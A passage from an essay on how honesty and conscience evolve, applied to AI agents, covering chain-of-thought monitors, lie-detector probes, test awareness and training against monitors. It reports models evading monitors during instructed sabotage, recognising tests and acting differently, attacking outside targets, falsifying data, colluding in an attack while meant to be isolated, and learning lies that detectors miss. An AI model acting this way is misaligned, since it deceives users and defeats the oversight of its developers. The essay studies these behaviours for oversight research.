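If anyone can meet anyone, the population tends to cycle. Non-social guilt displaces social guilt because it lowers an agent's payoff less, unemotional defectors displace non-social guilt because they can exploit it, and social guilt can then displace the defectors. With the standard payoffs and ten rounds, that last step requires *γ* + 11*γ*ₛ to be less than 18. Social guilt became common only when reading partners lowered an agent's payoff very little, and non-social guilt never became common.

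The results change when agents meet only their neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed 900 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours, and 1,000 agents on networks where a few hubs had many connections. Clusters of emotional agents and cooperators could then protect agents with non-social guilt from defectors. On the networks with hubs, non-social guilt became common across a wide range of costs when cooperation brought large benefits. On the grid with large benefits, unemotional cooperators often prevailed because clustering protected them without guilt.

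Concern for others can therefore spread without readable minds. *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2013) likewise finds that migration between generations determines whether competition produces selfish people or people who care about others.

Readable code would make it easier to check a partner for guilt, which favours social guilt. It would also make it harder to display guilt without suffering the penalty it carries, a trick that the guilt models leave out. But social guilt is conditional, because it stops when the partner shows none. In that respect it is more like DUPOC's rule than like sympathy. Non-social guilt is closer to an unconditional conscience, and it survived in the models because of which agents met each other.

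### The first to commit

Visible commitments can also help an agent exploit others, as visible spite helped a firm whose rival adjusted to it. A firm can gain even more with a fixed action. Suppose that two firms sell the same product (*κ* = −1), and one is visibly committed to selling 0.5*m*, more than the 0.333*m* that each of two egoists would sell. Its earnings depend on its rival's policy:

| The rival | The committed firm earns | The rival earns |
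|---|---|---|
| Adjusts to the commitment and sells 0.25*m* | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Always sells 0.333*m* | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Has also committed to selling 0.5*m* | 0 | 0 |

Two egoists would have earned 0.111 each. Each firm would therefore like to commit before the other does, but if both commit without seeing what the other has done, both get nothing. This is a commitment race, in which agents gain by binding themselves before they have thought about how others might respond, because whoever is still thinking will have to adjust. The same race can arise in program games. Once Bob has submitted the program that cooperates only 60% of the time, Ann does best to accept his terms.

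Random pairing limits this somewhat. In a population of only rigid firms, committed to 0.5*m*, and egoists that adjust, the rigid firms spread until they make up 2/11 of the population, or about 18%. Above that share, they meet each other too often to keep spreading. Readability weakens this limit, because an agent that can read its partner first can commit only against those that will yield, and so avoid the losses that rigid firms suffer when they meet each other.

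A rival can defend itself better by refusing to adjust. If it always sells 0.333*m*, the committed firm earns 0.083, less than it would have earned as an ordinary egoist, so the commitment is no longer profitable. But once the firm has committed, refusing to adjust lowers the rival's own profit by about 0.007. The rival therefore needs some way to bind itself to refusing, just as the farmer needed anger to go to court over his wheat.

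Agents who stand firm against everyone can't be extorted, but they also ignore helpful commitments. In the workshop, a visible altruist earns more than an egoist only if her partner works harder in response. If everyone stands firm, no partner does this, so visible altruism brings no advantage.

A more selective policy is to resist only unfair demands, and only as often as necessary. Suppose Bob's terms give him 4.8 and Ann 2.4, and both get 2 if she refuses. If she accepts with probability *q*, Bob averages 2 + 2.8*q*, which is less than the 4 he would get from equal cooperation when *q* is below about 0.71. If she accepts 70% of the time, Bob averages 3.96 and Ann 2.28. Both do better than if she always refused, and Bob still has a reason to offer equal terms. But Ann's policy deters Bob only if he can read it before he commits himself.

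## What selection favours when minds cannot be read

When nobody can read minds, a policy won't deter Bob and a conscience won't attract partners. If people also pair at random, selection leads to defection in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, as in the models of hidden preferences. Honest conduct can still last if something changes who meets whom or changes the payoffs, such as a shared future or a penalty for cheating. But an arrangement that rewards honest behaviour doesn't necessarily favour an honest disposition.

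### Repeated play

Suppose that two players have a probability *δ* of meeting again after each round. Each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Cooperating throughout earns 4 a round, for an average total of 4/(1 − *δ*). Defecting now earns 6, followed by 2 in every later round, for an average total of 6 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when *δ* is one-half or more. When *δ* is 0.8, cooperating earns 20 and defecting earns 14.

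The players must not know which round will be the last. If they did, they would defect in that round. They would then also defect in the round before it, since nothing they did there could affect the last round, and so on back to the first.

They must also notice when a partner cheats. If they notice only a fraction *d* of defections, the condition becomes

*δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *d*).

For repeated play to sustain cooperation, the chance of another round must be at least two-thirds if partners notice half of all defections, and about 91% if they notice one in ten. These figures assume that a cheat can't tell which defections will be noticed. A cheat who can tell will cooperate when watched and defect when not, however long the relationship lasts. Repeated play therefore rewards honest behaviour under observation, and it favours an honest disposition only if it is hard to know when someone is watching.

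*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models from 2024 and 2025 in four games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with half the standard payoffs. One model played both with and without reasoning, making six players. The researchers told each player to maximize its own points. In games played only once, the newer models defected almost every time, while the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most games.

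The researchers then added four arrangements. Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 0.8. Under reputation, players changed partners each round and saw a record of the new partner's past play. Under mediation, players could let a third party choose for them, according to a plan everyone knew. Under contracts, payments between the players depended on what each did. The table shows how far each arrangement raised average payoffs from full defection (0%) towards full cooperation (100%). The last column shows the results after simulated selection, in which better-scoring models became more common.

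| Arrangement | All six players equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection for payoff reduced cooperation in single games and raised it almost to the maximum under three of the arrangements. The same models cooperated in repeated games and defected in single ones, and the reasoning they wrote before choosing was mostly about their own payoff. The experiment shows that cooperation can spread among agents that pursue only their own score. The researchers had told the models to maximize their payoff, so the results don't show how they would behave without that instruction.

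### Reputation and disposable identities

Repetition works poorly in a large population, where partners rarely meet twice. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* describes the usual substitute, in which people help those who have helped others. This requires a record that strangers can consult.

The language models made poor use of such records. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Giving them more information also made the results worse. In theory it should help, because someone who defects against a known cheat looks like a cheat herself to an observer who sees only her last move. With a fuller record, the observer could tell the difference. Tewolde and colleagues note that people, too, often judge reputations by simple rules.

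A record also has to stay attached to its owner. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an AI agent that can either serve its customers honestly or steal what they have entrusted to it. If it steals, it starts again with a damaged reputation or under a new identity. It stays honest if the business it would lose and the direct cost of starting again add up to more than it could steal.

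With the standard payoffs, a cheat who changes identity after every defection earns 6 each round if everyone trusts newcomers. Suppose instead that newcomers must first spend *k* rounds in which nobody trusts them and they earn 2. The cheat then averages

(2*k* + 6)/(*k* + 1),

which is 4 when *k* is 1 and 3.33 when *k* is 2. An honest agent earns 4 once people trust it, so two rounds of distrust are enough to make honesty better in the long run. Honest newcomers have to go through those rounds as well, and lose 4 units in total.

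A good reputation also increases the temptation to cheat, because customers entrust more to an agent with a better record. Suppose an agent earns a monthly fee of 1% of the money it manages. Stealing the money would bring in as much as 100 months of honest work, whether the agent manages ten thousand dollars or ten million. If it could rebuild its business within a year, fear of losing its reputation would not keep it honest.

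Existing registries make reputations easy to build. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries in which AI agents record their identities and receive ratings. Its contracts have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that more than 98% of the feedback records on three blockchains have neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. A single top rating lifts the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90, so an owner with two identities could use one to give the other that rating.

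Even genuine ratings can mislead, because an agent can build a good record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out. Customers who then trust it with something valuable have little evidence about how it will behave. An unscrupulous agent earns as much as an honest one if it behaves well whenever its conduct is recorded, and it earns more if it can also cheat when its conduct isn't recorded.

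### Bonds and penalties

*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that trust in machines can't depend on social pressure, because nobody can shame, imprison or meaningfully fine an AI agent. It proposes leaving enforcement to smart contracts, blockchain programs that can release or withhold money automatically. The point about fines is overstated. An agent that controls money can post a bond that it forfeits if it cheats, and a court can fine its owner if she can be found.

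Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 2 units more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. If every defector forfeits a bond, a bond of more than 2 units makes cooperation the better choice. If only a fraction *d* of defections are detected, the bond has to be more than 2/*d* units, so it must exceed 20 units when one in ten defections is detected.

Gatta and colleagues stress that bonds cost honest agents money too. Suppose that tying up the money costs a fraction *i* of the bond each round. The smallest bond that deters cheating then costs an honest agent about 2*i*/*d* a round, while cooperation earns it 2 more than mutual defection. Bonding is therefore worthwhile only if *i* is less than *d*. For example, if tying up money costs 5% a round, more than 5% of cheats must get caught.

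One response is to require bonds only where the stakes justify them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a system that uses customer ratings for low-stakes tasks and bond-backed checks or cryptographic proofs for high-stakes ones.

Contracts can work without a bond, but generally both sides have to accept them. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that players will not reach cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each can only commit to payments on their own. In the experiments, the language models proposed contracts, voted on them and then decided whether to accept the winning contract.

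A bond gives an unscrupulous agent the same reason to behave well as everyone else, so selection does not favour a conscience. Selection may even disfavour one if bonds cover only some dealings, because an agent with a conscience gives up profitable chances to cheat in the others, while an agent that is honest only under bond takes them.

### When like meets like

Repeated play, reputation and bonds all require someone to find out what an agent did. Alger and Weibull (2012) show in *Homo Moralis* that partly moral preferences can evolve even when they are completely hidden, as long as people with the same preferences tend to meet. Such meetings are plausible among humans, who often deal with relatives, neighbours and people who share their culture.

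The index of assortativity, *σ*, measures this tendency. It is how much more likely a person is to meet a given type if she belongs to that type herself, when one of the types is rare. At 0, people meet at random, and at 1, each type meets only itself. A rare defector among cooperators meets another defector with probability *σ*, and so averages

2*σ* + 6(1 − *σ*) = 6 − 4*σ*.

This is less than the cooperators' 4 when *σ* is above one-half. The defector does badly because he keeps meeting other defectors, even though nobody recognises him.

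Hamilton's rule for relatives gives the same threshold. *Evolution of Cooperation* states that selection favours helping a relative when relatedness exceeds the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. Here that ratio is 2/4, so full siblings, whose relatedness is one-half, are exactly at the threshold.

Alger and Weibull ask which preferences would lead people to behave this way. Let π(*x*, *y*) be the fitness payoff from playing *x* against *y*. A person whom they call *homo moralis* maximizes

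(1 − *κ*)π(*x*, *y*) + *κ*π(*x*, *x*).

The first term is her own payoff. The second is what she would get if her partner acted as she does, and *κ* is the weight she puts on the second term. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers the first payoff by 2 and raises the second by 2, so she cooperates when *κ* is above one-half.

Their main result is that evolution favours a *κ* equal to *σ*. A rare mutant meets residents with probability 1 − *σ* and its own kind with probability *σ*, so its average payoff is the expression above with *σ* in place of *κ*. Residents whose *κ* equals *σ* already choose the action that maximizes this expression, so a mutant that acts differently can't do better. If people meet at random, *σ* is 0 and evolution favours pure self-interest.

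The preference also comes in degrees. When two people contribute to something they both enjoy, someone with a *κ* of 0.5 keeps contributing until she gives up one and a half times as much for the last unit as it brings her. A selfish person would stop when the two amounts were equal.

Matching like with like does more for an honest disposition than any of the other substitutes, because *homo moralis* behaves the same way whether or not anyone finds out. However, selection still acts on behaviour, so a person who cooperated from habit would do equally well. *Homo moralis* also does not act out of care for her partner. She gives no weight to his payoff and asks instead what would happen if they both acted alike.

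Her morality may also depend on meeting her own kind. Wang and Wu cite work by Jonathan Newton, who let the degree of assortativity itself evolve and found that such preferences can prevail when they come with a tendency to match with one's own kind.

### Agents that humans cannot read

AI agents may interact with copies of themselves very often, since a company can run thousands of instances of one model. They may also be able to read or predict one another when humans can't read any of them. Cooperation could then develop among the agents without extending to people.

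An agent might cooperate with other agents but cheat humans. Other agents can verify how it will treat them, so it earns 4 from each. Humans trust it unless they recognise it as a cheat, which they do with probability *p*, so it earns an average of 6 − 4*p* from them. An agent that is honest with everyone earns 4 from every encounter, so the cheat does better whenever *p* is below one-half. For example, if *p* is 0.2 and half of all encounters are with humans, the cheat averages 4.6.

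Humans might eventually refuse to trust any agent. That would protect them, but it wouldn't bring honesty back, because honest and two-faced agents would both earn 2 from humans and selection would no longer favour one over the other.

Making agents better at reading each other doesn't solve this, because an agent loses nothing when its partner cheats a human. The result could change if humans judged agents as a group, because each cheat would then lose business for all of them. In the example, agents that recognised a two-faced partner could defect against it, which would cut its average from 4.6 to 3.6. But each agent that defected would give up the 4 it could have earned by cooperating. Every agent would therefore prefer to leave the punishment to others, which is a second-order free-rider problem.

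Assortative matching may not help humans either. Some writers trace human kindness to ancestors who dealt mostly with neighbours following similar strategies. They doubt this carries over to AI, because a powerful system would have little reason to expect its choices to match ours. But an agent that couldn't tell humans from its own kind, or that used one set of values for everyone because that was simpler, might still treat humans well.

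METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated and worked together in July 2026, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on another company.

### Would lying be hard for an AI?

Humans would be safer with unreadable agents if the agents found it hard to lie, but some writers on AI safety think AIs won't. They think people find lying difficult and unnatural because of a particular evolutionary history, perhaps including an arms race in which reactions such as crying became hard to fake. They see no reason for an AI to have the same difficulty, since training puts it under different pressures.

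Critics reply that evolution can't select directly for a trait as complex as finding it hard to lie. It selects genes, which influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and people come to find lying hard as they grow up. On this view, researchers should ask what happens during a human life to make lying hard, and whether anything similar could happen in training. An AI might also come to find lying hard by a route that has no human counterpart.

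The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The writer who made the original argument says she meant only that AIs and humans come about in very different ways, so humans' difficulty with lying is weak evidence about AI. That is reasonable, but it does little to support the stronger prediction that AIs will lie easily.

Others doubt that people find lying hard. They suspect that people constantly deceive others and avoid discomfort by believing their own excuses. People are bad at spotting lies, which is compatible with this view.

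In Frank's theory, whether others can detect a lie matters more than whether lying takes effort. An AI might need extra computation to keep a false story consistent, but a customer who saw only its finished answer would see no sign of that effort. Training could also teach a system to be honest only where its developers check, whether with human graders or with detectors that read its internal activity.

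### How people choose between humans and AI

People often treat AI partners worse than human ones. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,552 participants showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew they were playing against a language model. Bazazi et al. note in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2025) that people are also more likely to exploit an AI than a human for personal gain. *When Trust Collides* (2025) reports that the effect of a partner's declared identity extends to repeated games.

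In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would choose an honest AI over a less honest human. The 675 participants played a version of the trust game. An investor could keep 10 points or give them to one of two candidates. Points given to a candidate tripled to 30. The investor could first send each candidate a question. Each candidate answered, then decided how many points to return if chosen. Groups changed every round, so individual candidates could not build a reputation.

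Some groups contained only humans. In the others, half the candidates were GPT-4o bots that had been given the rules but no advice on strategy. In the first study's mixed groups, where nobody knew about the bots, the bots returned an average of 19.1 points and the human candidates 11.4. The bots were also recognisable by their much longer messages, which averaged about 120 characters compared with 48 for humans.

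Investors still chose humans 53% of the time, which is not reliably different from half. Their choices followed the returns they expected, so they had no evident prejudice against bots. But they underestimated the bots throughout and came to overestimate the humans, expecting 13.7 points from them in the last round when humans actually returned 9.7. Jiang and colleagues conclude that investors had mistakenly attributed the bots' generosity to humans.

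In the second study, some groups saw labels that identified the bots. Investors in these groups chose humans 59% of the time in the first two rounds but only 42% in the last five. By the end they expected 18.2 points from a bot and 13.4 from a human. Even with the labels, they overestimated humans. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025) is a fuller account by the same team, with three experiments and 975 participants. It reports the same pattern.

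If selection followed earnings, it would have favoured the humans in these groups, with or without labels. Without labels, bots and humans received about equal numbers of investments, but the bots returned more of the money. In the second study, bots kept about 5.5 points per investment on average and humans kept 9.5. With labels, bots averaged roughly 6.3 points and humans 7.5 over the last five rounds. The bots would have needed about 62% of the investments to earn more than the humans, and they got 58%. Labels greatly reduced the disadvantage of being generous, but didn't remove it within ten rounds.

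The labels worked because every bot ran on the same model and behaved similarly. Investors could learn from a label what kind of candidate they faced, but nothing about the individual. A selfish bot would have carried the same label and, like a falsebeard, profited from the trust the others had earned.

People can also trust an AI that doesn't deserve it. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied romance-baiting scams, in which a scammer builds a relationship with a victim in order to exploit them. Participants exchanged messages with a human and with a language model that followed the same instructions. They trusted the model more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. They complied with the model 46% of the time, significantly more often than with the human. If developers or customers selected agents by how much people trusted them, they would favour skill at winning trust, which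 helps a scammer as much as an honest agent.

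## How readable current AI systems are, and what training on the readings does

An AI system's customers usually see only its messages. Its developer can also read its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes an input). Many systems also write a chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The same system can therefore be partly readable to its developer and nearly opaque to everyone else.

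Independent testers have partial access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three days of tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought on two of those days. It couldn't read the chain of thought of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with an older model.

### Why the weights are not enough

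The programs in the open-source games were short, and a programmer had written each line for a reason. Training sets a neural network's weights automatically, and the largest models have about a trillion of them. The Luo Lab at Stanford notes that researchers can inspect every component of a language model, but how the components work together remains unclear. A DUPOC, which defects unless it finds a proof that its partner will cooperate, would therefore almost certainly defect against a language model.

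Running the network requires no proof, but it shows only what the network does with the inputs someone has tried. The inputs can change whether a model answers truthfully. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, gave models trivia questions they could answer correctly, sometimes with instructions that encouraged honesty and sometimes with instructions that encouraged lying. The same weights produced both true and false answers, so someone who reads the weights but not the instructions is missing part of what determines the answer.

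An owner can also change the weights after a partner has read them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares Llama 3 8B, which refuses a request for bomb-making instructions, with an edited copy that has the same size and structure but complies.

A partner therefore needs proof that the program she inspected is the one now running. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, can show that two files are identical, but not that either one is producing the answers she receives. Some processors can sign a statement of what software they have loaded. She then has to trust the processor's maker instead of the system's owner, and the statement has to cover the instructions and any later additions to the network as well as the original weights. If she has her own copy of everything, she can rerun some of the answers to check that they match,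 but few companies would give her one.

### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought is easier to follow than a trillion weights because it is in ordinary language. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured whether a person could follow the text and whether it contained all the reasoning needed for the answer. The leading models of the time did well on both. A few months earlier, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had asked which training pressures and network designs might make the text less informative.

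A model's written reasoning is informative for much the same reason that Frank thought a blush was. It began as a by-product, because models write out their working to solve hard problems rather than to persuade an observer. It stops being a good signal if the model no longer needs to write its reasoning down, or if it can change what it writes without changing how it reasons.

Both changes are under way in Astra. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can complete without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. Astra also tends to write shorter chains of thought than Sol, and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. OpenAI found that this explained most of the drop in how much a monitor could learn from the text. When the two models' chains of thought were equally long, much, but not all, of the difference disappeared. In one health test,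 a change to the question shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the change.

To measure control, the researchers asked models to follow a rule in their chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 1.7%. Following a rule about capital letters is harmless, but it shows that models are becoming able to shape this text on request, like a person who could produce or suppress a blush.

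OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so a task that requires written reasoning still leaves evidence. In one set of tests, the researchers told Astra to carry out secret sabotage during a coding job. It often got past a monitor that read only its chain of thought, but almost never past a sensitive monitor that also saw its actions. The monitoring system in everyday use did less well, and sometimes failed to treat the sabotage as urgent.

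OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitors, and concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't rely on its chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's design also worried several safety experts. Astra is a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before it produces any text. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might take the technique further, until models did all their reasoning without putting it into text.

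### Reading activations for lies

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property, such as deception, from a model's activations. Researchers usually train one on examples of honest and dishonest answers. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set its threshold, and correcting it lowers the share of lies caught to 73.2%. Such a probe would still pass honest answers about 3.7 times as often as lies, whereas people judging strangers trust cooperators only about 1.5 times as often as defectors.

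That result concerns models that someone has told to lie. A partner has more to fear from a model that training has made deceptive, but it is hard to test lie detectors fairly on such models. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it may come to believe this, or it may repeat the words without any belief about the sky. The model isn't lying in either case, so a lie detector that doesn't flag the statement hasn't failed.

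Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose chains of thought showed that they believed one thing and said another. One kind, for example, believed the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, but when she asked, it denied having any information about her gender.

The researchers compared detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. On prompted lies, two probes and a method based on the probabilities of a model's answers scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models, the two older methods fell to 0.52 and 0.50, and a new probe scored 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but this overstates how well it detects lies, because the researchers had chosen models whose beliefs were visible there.

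The new probe falls just short of the two-thirds accuracy that Frank's model requires, and the older methods hardly improve on a coin toss.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) likewise notes that detectors that work on one type of lie often fail on another, particularly when nothing in the conversation reveals the lie. However, Cooney and colleagues found that detection of prompted lies improved with capability across 31 models. More capable models may be easier to read in this respect, but nobody has shown that the same holds for lies that come from training.

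### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Probes can also look for emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, including "guilty", "sympathetic" and "indignant". They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gave them a pattern of activation for each emotion, which they could look for when the model processed other text. The pattern for guilt made words such as "conscience" and "shame" more likely, and it became active when a user wrote about forgetting her mother's birthday.

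These patterns also affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "blissful" pattern while the model considered an activity, its preference for that activity rose, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it. Strengthening desperation made the model more likely to use blackmail and to cheat on tasks, while strengthening calm made both less likely. Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and leave open whether the model feels anything.

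Frank's theory requires an internal state that changes conduct and that others can see, and these experiments come closer to finding one in a machine than one might expect. Unlike a conscience, though, the patterns mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the model uses the same patterns for the user and for characters in a story. An observer who sees that guilt is active doesn't know whose guilt it is, or whether it will still be active when the model has a chance to cheat. The most notable effects on misconduct also came from desperation and calm, whereas in Frank's theory guilt holds a person to a promise.

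A model's output can also fail to match these patterns. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model to suppress emotional language might leave the underlying patterns in place and teach it to conceal them.

### Recognising a test

Any of these readings could be accurate during a test and still mislead a partner if the system recognises the test and behaves differently elsewhere, which would be an undetectable deviation.

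OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff's coding work, with another model simulating the outside tools, to estimate how often models mention being tested. Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models.

Apollo's tests gave much higher rates. Astra mentioned such awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the lower of those settings. These figures count only what the models wrote down, so actual awareness could be more common, especially in a model that writes less.

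Good behaviour is hard to interpret when a model often recognises that it is being tested. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo considers low rates of misconduct weak evidence about Astra's dispositions, because Astra often suspected a test and the testing period was short. OpenAI's replays partly address the concern about test recognition. Astra drew 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol drew 73, and a similar gap remained after the researchers removed every case in which either model had mentioned a test.

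Models can also be wrong about whether a situation is real. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, and it attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt. That isn't entirely reassuring, because in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before overstepping their limits.

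Tests deter cheating less when an agent can recognise some of them. Suppose an agent earns 4 by dealing honestly and 6 by cheating a real customer, but only 2 by cheating in a test, because customers then avoid it. If it can't tell tests from real encounters, honesty earns at least as much as cheating when at least half of all encounters are tests. Now suppose half of all encounters are tests and the agent recognises half of those tests. Only a third of the encounters that look real are then tests, so cheating in them earns 4.67 on average, compared with 4 for honesty. Testers would have to make two-thirds of all encounters tests for honesty to earn as much as cheating again. If the agent recognised nine tests in ten, they would need ten tests for every real encounter.

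### Training with an imperfect lie detector

Developers can also use a reading to decide which behaviour to reward. Training then works like selection, with reward playing the role of fitness. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether such training makes a model honest or only good at getting past the lie detector.

The researchers built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

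The researchers assumed that ordinary reviewers prefer the deceptive answer unless something alerts them. They trained a probe on 5% of the examples to flag deceptive answers, and a more careful reviewer would check any answer it flagged. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. A false alarm didn't lower the reward for a true answer, because the careful reviewer would approve the answer. A simulated reviewer was more likely to prefer the answer with the higher reward, and chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time.

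They then trained models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, on these preferences in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses fixed pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. In group relative preference optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several new answers to each question, a second model trained on the reviewers' preferences scores them, and training makes the highest-scoring answers more likely. A model trained with GRPO can therefore learn answers that appear nowhere in the original data.

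| Training method | Lies in the data that the detector caught | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose abruptly once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. The model then lied in more than 85% of its answers, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of these lies. With DPO, lying increased only gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

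The amount of lying also depended on how strongly training penalised drift from an honest starting model. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

### Why Frank's condition is not enough

If the detector catches a share *d* of lies whatever the model does, a lie earns on average

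2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d*.

Telling the truth earns a reward of 1, so lying should stop earning more than honesty once the detector catches a third of lies. But the models trained with GRPO kept lying until it caught more than two-thirds of them.

The detectors in these experiments also met Frank's condition that honest people must look honest more than twice as often as cheats do. A detector that catches 57% of lies and almost never flags an honest answer passes honest answers about 2.3 times as often as lies. Selection still produced a model that lied 93% of the time.

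Both calculations assume that lies stay equally easy to detect, but the 57% applies to lies in the original data. Training moved the model towards the kind of lie that the detector misses, so the share the detector caught fell almost to zero. Frank's condition also leaves out selection on the signal itself.

The accurate detectors didn't remove the incentive to lie either, because an undetected lie still earned twice as much reward as the truth. Cundy and Gleave suggest that with a good detector, the data contained so few undetected lies that the scoring model never learned to reward them. With a better scoring model, GRPO generally produced more lying at the same level of detection. They also expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, which could raise the accuracy a detector needs.

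As in Frank's defence against mimics, honesty lasts here because successful lies are hard for selection to find. DPO and the penalty for drift make them harder to find, but neither removes the reward for a lie that succeeds.

More encouragingly, many of the lies that passed still had higher detector scores than true answers. A stricter threshold would have caught them, but would also have raised more false alarms.

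### Later results on training against monitors

Cundy and Gleave kept their probe fixed while the model changed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares fixed probes with probes refitted throughout training. Fixed probes soon stopped being useful, because the model's scores improved while its behaviour did not. Training against refitted probes reduced harmful answers and lying, with little loss of general ability. A new probe could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty in the trained models about as well as in the originals.

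Models trained against refitted harmfulness probes, however, rarely refused a dangerous request. They often answered as if the user had asked for something innocent, for example by giving a recipe for a delicious "bomb" dish instead of instructions for a weapon. That answer is safe enough, but it isn't the same as understanding the request and declining it.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared training on probe scores with training on scores from a text-only classifier. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen toxic answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

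| Source of the training signal | Toxic answers after training | AUC of probes kept out of training | AUC of newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The model gave toxic answers 23% of the time before training. Training on probes left it slightly more toxic than training on text did, but also easier to read. The model was small, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. Toxicity is also visible in the text, so a model has less to gain from representing one thing and saying another than it would with lies.

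The experiments support no general rule about whether training against a monitor ruins it or is safe. Wehner and Fritz cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which reinforcement learning defeated standard probes but not some other designs. Cundy and Gleave cite a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model when its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat. The model's chain of thought changed so that it didn't trigger the monitor. The outcome depends on whether the model can more easily change its conduct or the monitor's reading, and so far researchers have had to run the training to find out which.

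### How training differs from evolution

In Frank's model, people judge whether a potential partner would cheat them, so they have good reason to judge carefully. Training separates the judge from the person at risk. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, lying was rewarded because inexpensive reviewers preferred it, but the lies would harm whoever later relied on the answers.

Unlike partners, the trainer can set the payoffs. If a detector catches a fifth of lies whatever the model does, a penalty of more than 3 for each detected lie makes lying unprofitable. No penalty is large enough to deter lying if the model can find lies that the detector never catches.

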